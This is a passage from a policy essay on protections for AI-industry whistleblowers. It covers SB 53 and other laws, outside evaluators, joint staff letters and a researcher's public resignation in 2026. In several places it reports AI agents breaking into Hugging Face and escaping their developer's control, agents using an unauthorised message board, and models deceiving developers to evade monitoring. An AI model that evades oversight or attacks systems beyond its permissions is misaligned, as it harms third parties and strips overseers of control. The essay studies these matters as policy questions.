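The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A tester who checks whether a model can help make biological weapons would almost certainly qualify. A product manager like Haugen would probably not, and an engineer who noticed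 agents using an unauthorised message board might not either. The text doesn't mention former employees. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from the protection, which could exclude outside specialists whom developers hire to test their models.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

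Employees can report more as violations of the law than it first appears, because a large developer, one with revenue above $500 million a year, must comply with the safety framework it has published. If a company promised in its framework to monitor certain tests and did not, an employee could report a breach of the law without having to predict a disaster. McDonald's argument about the boosters' approved temperature range likewise did not require him to predict one. But the company writes the framework, and a vague promise is hard to break, so the rule also gives developers a reason to promise less.

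The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This could help a researcher who knows that a published risk report leaves out the worst result. Haugen had to connect her evidence to Facebook's investors, but a covered employee in California would not have to show that the statement misled investors.

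The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent researchers. "A federal authority" may or may not include an individual member of Congress, so a cautious employee would ask a lawyer before going to one.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the act overall but credits it for this channel and for making companies post notices of employees' rights.

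An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In a fast-moving company, the order may help more than damages several years later, because it could put a tester back at work while the model is still being discussed.

SB 53 lets employees report more than the attorney general can act on. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's duties, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely counts as large. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million. If an employee reports a grave danger that violates no rule, the attorney general can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the act gives no one the power to stop the release.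 The FDA similarly had evidence about cigarettes but lacked the authority to act on it.

From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on what covered employees have reported. The reports should provide the first official figures on how often AI safety staff use a legal channel.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly puts duties on developers. Their staff in New York can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which since 2022 has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. Staff normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and cases where the employer might destroy evidence.

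Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The state's general whistleblower law has covered dangers as well as violations since January 2025. California's SB 53 therefore covers a narrower range of disclosures than the general whistleblower laws of two other states, though most of the leading developers' staff work in California.

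The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, such as contractors, job applicants and former staff. Reports must concern a breach of EU law. Ignoring a serious danger may qualify, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The Commission said then that legal protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act would begin in August 2026.

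The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities fail to act within three months or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal in California under European employment law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
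| New York, general law | Current and former employees, and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors and government agencies |
| European Union, directive | Almost anyone who learned of it through work | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities, and sometimes the public |
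| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

### Would the old warnings have qualified in California?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of the following:

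- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The fair comparison for the old industrial products is an AI model that causes the same kind and amount of harm.

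Seven people died in the Challenger disaster, far fewer than the law requires. But NASA later paid about $1.7 billion for a replacement shuttle, so the warning might meet the threshold for property damage, and the loss certainly came from a single incident. The warning would still fail the law's test of conduct, because a model that wrongly told engineers a seal was safe in the cold would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped anyone's control. A whistleblower would also have to show a danger to public health or safety, which is harder when most of the qualifying loss is a spacecraft.

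The usual official estimate is that cigarette smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, or more than 1,300 a day. Despite this toll, there is no single incident, because each smoker becomes ill separately, after years of smoking.

Thousands of people drank water contaminated with PFAS for decades. Calling the whole contamination one incident would greatly stretch the word's meaning. If each day's discharge is a separate incident, no single day comes near the threshold.

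Even if social media made millions of teenagers slightly more depressed, there would again be no single incident. The $17 billion that Meta agreed to pay the states wouldn't count as property damage either.

| Warning | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Single incident | Listed conduct | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Probably, through property | Yes | No | No |
| Cigarettes | Yes | No | No | No |
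| PFAS | Probably, over decades | No | No | No |
| Teenage users | Possibly, over years | No | No | No |

None of the warnings would have qualified as a warning of danger under SB 53, and neither would a warning about an AI harm that spreads in the same way. If a chatbot contributed to 500 additional suicides a year across the country, the toll would be ten times the law's threshold, but an employee who reported only the danger would have no protection because the deaths would be separate.

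Warnings about a pandemic or a large autonomous cyberattack fit the definition well. The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case. The conduct matches, since agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and escaped OpenAI's control, but no reported loss came close to $1 billion. An employee who had warned about it would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an escape could do far more damage than this one did. That belief is plausible, but having to defend it in court after losing a job would be frightening.

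California's legislators had reasons for a narrow definition. Governor Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. SB 53 was meant for catastrophes, other laws cover ordinary consumer harms, and any Californian employee can still report a suspected violation of law under an older statute. A broad test might also protect employees who send confidential material to the government over minor disagreements. These reasons justify limiting the burdensome duties on developers, but they are less convincing as grounds for limiting who can safely talk to the attorney general, since reading a report that turns out to be unimportant takes the state little effort.

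### The proposed federal whistleblower law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers violations of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, so it would fit the OpenAI employees' complaints about lax security.

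Much of the bill's procedure comes from aviation law. An employee complains to the Secretary of Labor and, if there is no final decision within 180 days, can take the case to a federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who wins gets the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. A researcher who lost more in unvested shares than in salary could recover much more if a court counted the shares as lost pay, which is doubled, than if it compensated for them separately.

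More of the old warnings would pass this test. Roger Boisjoly could name the joint, the temperature and the flight, so the danger he described was very specific. A warning about cigarettes should pass too. A warning about PFAS is a harder case. When Teresa Chambers, a dismissed chief of the US Park Police, challenged her removal, a federal appeals court applied the same phrase by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A harm that takes 20 years to appear is weak on how soon it might occur. Kris Hansen might not have qualified in 1998, because she believed that PFOS was harmless. The result for the teenage-user warning would depend on how a judge interpreted small average effects across very many people.

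The wording is also awkward because it protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, while a tester often wants to report the danger before the company has had time to respond. A sensible court would probably protect that tester anyway, particularly for a report to a manager, but a few more words in the bill would settle the matter.

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill shows no action since the Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on May 15, 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's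 best chance of a vote.

### Bills that would create a stronger recipient

A protected report still needs a recipient who can act on the danger. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would give the US government more power to do so. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test the models. Negotiators were also discussing how the government might block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with a role for the federal courts. The senators included Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

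The duty to take reasonable steps would help dissenters by making some dangers violations of federal law. An employee who thought a safeguard was unreasonably weak could then report a violation. How much this helped would depend on what "reasonable" meant, which Rozen could not establish.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. President Trump had said existing powers were adequate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson warning Congress to "not smother American innovation". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, and wrote that "industry-led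 evaluations are not enough".

A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, goes further on emergencies. It has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan. A BillTrack50 summary says the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An official with that power could act on a tester's warning before a release, which no agency could do for Boisjoly.

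These bills could also remove some existing protection. Both the Senate draft and the House bill would override certain state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. SB 53 lets a Californian employee report either a breach of the state's rules for developers or a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If Congress cancelled those rules without adding a whistleblower section, the employee would lose the first ground for reporting, which is easier to meet, and have to rely on the second.

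### Assessors who come by invitation

An outside assessor can understand a technical warning much faster than most government offices. METR saw the agents' messages at OpenAI and internal data on progress at Anthropic, but both companies could redact its reports, and it had no power to delay a release. METR could still tell readers that important evidence was missing, which an employee bound by a nondisclosure agreement cannot safely do.

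The main objection is that a company can withdraw an invitation. An assessor who wants to come back has a reason to be lenient, and a company that expects a bad review can avoid one by not inviting anyone. Suppose 3 of 10 developers have serious gaps in their monitoring, and 1 of those 3 invites an assessor, along with 6 of the other 7. Even if every review is accurate, the published reviews will show gaps at 1 developer in 7, or 14%, when the true figure for all 10 is 30%.

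METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against the first worry. METR sharply criticised the company's February risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it access later in the year. This evidence is limited to one assessor at one company, and Anthropic had a reputation to protect because it has publicly argued for outside review.

OpenAI published principles for outside access in September 2026. This makes a later refusal easier to notice, but the principles are the company's own and do not give an assessor a legal right to enter.

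Nuclear power has a stronger arrangement. Michael Peck worked at the Diablo Canyon plant as a government inspector, so the plant's owner could not remove him for asking questions it disliked. The auditors in the Senate draft would have some of the same independence. But government inspectors would need enough expertise to understand AI developers' work, and the developers can pay people with that expertise far more than an agency can.

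Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for both whistleblowers and outside evaluators, but neither SB 53 nor the proposed US federal act lists private assessors among the people to whom an employee may report. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for what he told METR, those conversations alone would not count as a protected disclosure under SB 53. He would have to show that he had raised the same danger with a manager or an authority, and that OpenAI had punished him for that.

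Legislators could fix this by adding accredited assessors to the list. The FRONTIER Act already proposes licensed "independent verification organizations" to check the largest developers, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A tester who thought a score of 55% was too low could then show the auditor her results and explain what she would do with ten more days. Her employer could not lawfully punish her for doing so.

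## Resigning in public and acting together

The law protects some employees who warn of a danger, but it rarely gives them any say in what the company does next. They may still have a say if the company would lose enough by ignoring them. Even dissenters who are right may lack this leverage, because it depends on how hard they are to replace, who might leave with them and who would listen to them afterwards.

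Suppose a tester asks for a ten-day delay that would cost her company $30 million, and says she will resign if she doesn't get it. Replacing her would cost $3 million, so a manager who thinks only about money will let her resign. If 20 equally valuable colleagues promise to leave with her, replacing them all would cost $63 million, and the manager should accept the delay. But if the manager expects only a quarter of the 21 to carry out the threat, the expected loss is about $16 million, and the manager will refuse again.

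In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, or leaving an organisation, and voice, or staying to complain. Someone who resigns in public and explains why uses both. Managers tend to listen to people who could easily leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. But when leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, depriving the organisation of its best critics.

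### Why Thiokol could ignore its engineers

Thiokol built its boosters in a thinly populated part of northern Utah, and few American companies made large solid-fuel rockets. An engineer who resigned over a seal might have had to move his family and look for work at another company that wanted NASA's business. Roger Boisjoly knew the booster joint unusually well, but Thiokol did not need his knowledge to launch the next morning. Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so Joe Kilminster signed it.

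Thiokol had leverage that night because George Hardy of NASA had said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, but the engineers could not use that leverage without the company's executives. The engineers also had no public audience, because few reporters could have judged a warning about cold rubber overnight, and NASA's leaders had not told the public that a shuttle might well kill its crew. After the accident, the engineers' testimony made news, and pressure from Congress got McDonald his responsibilities back.

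### What AI developers stand to lose

AI researchers are in a much better position. Several rich companies compete for them, and in June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Many researchers have enough savings to go without a salary for a while. They can also speak directly to the public about a subject that already worries many people.

Recruits have influence even before they start work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is judging his own strategy, but companies that compete hard for researchers have an obvious reason to care what researchers want.

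Executives' public statements help too. Boisjoly had to convince managers who thought a fatal accident was extremely unlikely. A researcher at Anthropic can start from a danger that the chief executive has already described in public, and argue only about what to do about it.

Staff don't share these advantages equally. If someone who trains models resigns, the next model may come out later, but if a safety tester resigns, it may come out sooner. The skills shortage may also end, because AI is doing more and more of the research. If that continues, a threat to resign will probably be less effective in a few years than it is now.

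### Staff letters from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff demonstrated how much power employees can have when they act together, but they used it against a board whose job was to restrain the chief executive. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. Investors had also pressed for his return, and many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they expected to sell shares soon at a high price.

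The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 had far less to withhold, since eight of them had already left their jobs. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They all asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to block criticism about risk, to create an anonymous route to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause the month before, after press coverage. California's later requirement for an anonymous channel may have been influenced by the letter, but legislators had other reasons for it.

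In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. By their account, the Pentagon was demanding permission to use AI models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the signatories urged their own leaders to do the same. They believed that officials were making each company fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's claim that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

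The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why this knowledge can matter so much. Among 100 researchers who all privately agree with a warning, one might say so in public unprompted, another once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher waits for two people instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would then see a lone eccentric instead of unanimous agreement, even though private opinion is the same in both cases. Organisers of a joint letter can avoid this problem by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together.

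The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these tools would slow development if that became necessary.

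The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Calling a letter dissent is odd when a chief executive has signed it. The signatories asked the government for the means to slow down later, and no employer had to agree to or refuse anything. This probably made the letter easy to sign, and it makes the letter a weak test of what 1,300 employees could achieve if they wanted something their employers did not.

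### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

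Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reproduces more of the thread, including Coxon's suggestion that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon also urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

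He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety rules. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive suspicion of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. The Next Web stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

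No published account shows that managers at Anthropic overruled Coxon in the strict sense, by rejecting an objection he had raised. He also didn't work on safety. His resignation is a test of what a researcher can achieve by leaving in public, but it reveals little about how Anthropic handles objections from its testers.

Several colleagues then agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan reports that Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure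 and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he and Coxon still disagreed about what to do.

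### Why so many people noticed

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. These figures count every appearance on a screen, so fewer people saw the posts, but the difference is still very large.

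paddo credits Coxon's colleagues, because people pay more attention to a resignation when the company's own head of alignment science confirms what it says. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was also readier to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not a good thing to build them rapidly.

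Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it is familiar, and repeat it themselves. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the number of views doesn't show that Coxon was more credible than Leike or Sharma. The agreement of Hubinger, Marks and Benton is better evidence, since they know what people at Anthropic think. But it is mainly evidence of what those people believe about the danger, and they could all be wrong.

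### What changed afterwards

Members of Congress reacted within hours. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’: U.S. lawmakers call for new rules* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader response than earlier warnings from AI staff had received. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session.

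Republican leaders were less interested. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering.

A famous event can get too much credit for what follows it. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same bill. But one of the three, John Thune, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on that legislation "for quite a while". Two days after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and according to Reason he and Representative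 Greg Casar introduced it that month. paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting it.

The training pauses are harder to attribute. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training "partly in response" to the July letter. But Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack also seems to have prompted many people to sign the letter, so it could easily have caused both the signatures and the pauses.

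In the table, a link is documented if the person who acted referred to the warning or responded to it directly. It is plausible if the warning gave them a reason to act but they also had other reasons. It is only a matter of timing if they were already doing the same thing or gave a different explanation.

| What happened | Possible cause | Link | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (summer 2026) | July letter | Plausible | Altman cited the Hugging Face attack |
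| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules (September 9) | Coxon | Timing | Pachocki had favoured binding rules two days before Coxon resigned |
| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators (September 12) | July letter | Plausible | Amodei signed the letter and used its title for his plan, but gave other reasons |
| The same commitment | Coxon | Timing | Amodei's two reasons do not include him |
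| Senators negotiate a safety bill (September) | Coxon | Timing | Thune was working on it in July |
| Sanders and Casar introduce their bill (September) | Coxon | Plausible | Sanders was already drafting it, but the publicity may have hurried him |
| New York City Council invites Coxon to testify (October 5) | Coxon | Documented | The council's speaker asked for him |
| Senator Bernie Moreno criticises Amodei (October 5) | Coxon | Documented | Moreno cites the resignation |
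| Anthropic delays training its next model (November 30) | Coxon | Timing | Amodei said no incident had prompted it |

Someone can be influenced by a warning without admitting it, so a few of these labels may give Coxon too little credit. For instance, Amodei may well have published his essay sooner because of the resignation, although he could hardly have worked out a three-step international plan in four days.

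The best-documented effects are modest. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the city considered a package of AI bills. The invitation gave Coxon a chance to influence the bills but did not itself change the law. Moreno's letter, sent the same day, had the opposite aim, since he wanted Amodei to talk less about extinction.

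### What dissenters give up by leaving

A researcher who resigns loses their place in the discussion and their access to the evidence. A former Anthropic employee, for example, can no longer comment on draft risk reports or read the unredacted versions. After a few months, the company can reply that the critic doesn't know about its latest safeguards, and the critic may have no way to check that claim.

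Resignations can also leave fewer people to object next time, as Hirschman feared. Suppose 6 people in a team of 20 would object to a rushed test. If 4 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, only 2 people will object to the next rushed test. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when many of its long-term safety staff left.

Coxon's departure had the opposite immediate effect at Anthropic and encouraged colleagues to speak. A month later, Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, still described Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger had told the public much the same thing as Coxon and could go on working on the problem. It isn't clear that he would have spoken publicly without Coxon, though. One of the researchers in Granovetter's example has to speak first, and that may be easier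 for a person who has already decided to leave.

### Agreeing with a warning and carrying on

It is easier to persuade executives that a danger exists if they have already named it, but they can also easily agree with a critic without changing course. paddo argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then restated the strategy that Coxon had resigned over. OpenAI was also moving ahead, and Nolan reports that on the day of the resignation the company told journalists that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

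In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal. Their support could mean that they share his concern, or that they don't expect the plan to burden them much.

Hirschman described a related problem in President Johnson's administration during the Vietnam War. Some officials who doubted the war stayed in their jobs and became accepted as its internal critics. Their colleagues listened politely, felt they had considered the other side, and continued as before. The critics could feel they had done their duty, which made them less likely to resign. A safety team could be in the same position if managers regularly invited its criticism but seldom changed a release because of it.

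Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Someone can consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and that a careful company should keep working on it, if they think the alternative is a less careful company. Agreeing with Coxon about the danger therefore does little to settle whether to continue. It would be more informative to know what evidence would make Amodei stop. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which again requires the objector to prove a great deal.

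His commitment to evaluators did at least lead to something outsiders can check. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. The evaluators won't slow development by themselves, but they could make it harder for the company to claim it is being careful when it isn't.

### Alarm, fatigue and self-promotion

Repeated warnings may lose their force, but the public was evidently not tired of them in September. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or joint statements about AI safety since 2023, and one of the latest drew by far the largest response. That may change later, because if the chance of catastrophe within a decade really is 10%, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen, and many people will then remember Hubinger as someone who was wrong. Specific, short-term predictions carry less of this risk.

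Extreme warnings can also put off people who might support a more limited request. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make predictions like Coxon's usually undermine their credibility, but the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI. Fortune (2026) complains that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did propose a temporary ban, but most of his readers have no power to impose one.

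Moreno called Amodei's approach "alarmist" and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious risks, and hiding the warning from investors would be much worse. The question is harder to answer if Moreno means that a company with these beliefs shouldn't be building the product. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the colleagues' agreement more shocking than the resignation.

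Other critics think the warnings are good for business. 404 Media describes a common view that talk of danger makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable, and helps established companies shape the rules in their favour. Amodei has also faced critics who blame his warnings for turning the public against AI. According to Fortune (2026), he replied in August that the main cause was a lack of trust and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Both criticisms could be partly right, since a warning might impress investors while frightening the public.

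Coxon is less open to the charge of self-promotion than the companies are, because he gave up his unvested Anthropic equity. Sceptics noted that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared. The timing shows that he planned the publicity, as most people with a message would, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Hubinger's estimate isn't a recent invention for investors either. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. These opinions can't establish the true risk, but they make it less likely that Anthropic's staff chose a frightening number to raise the share price.
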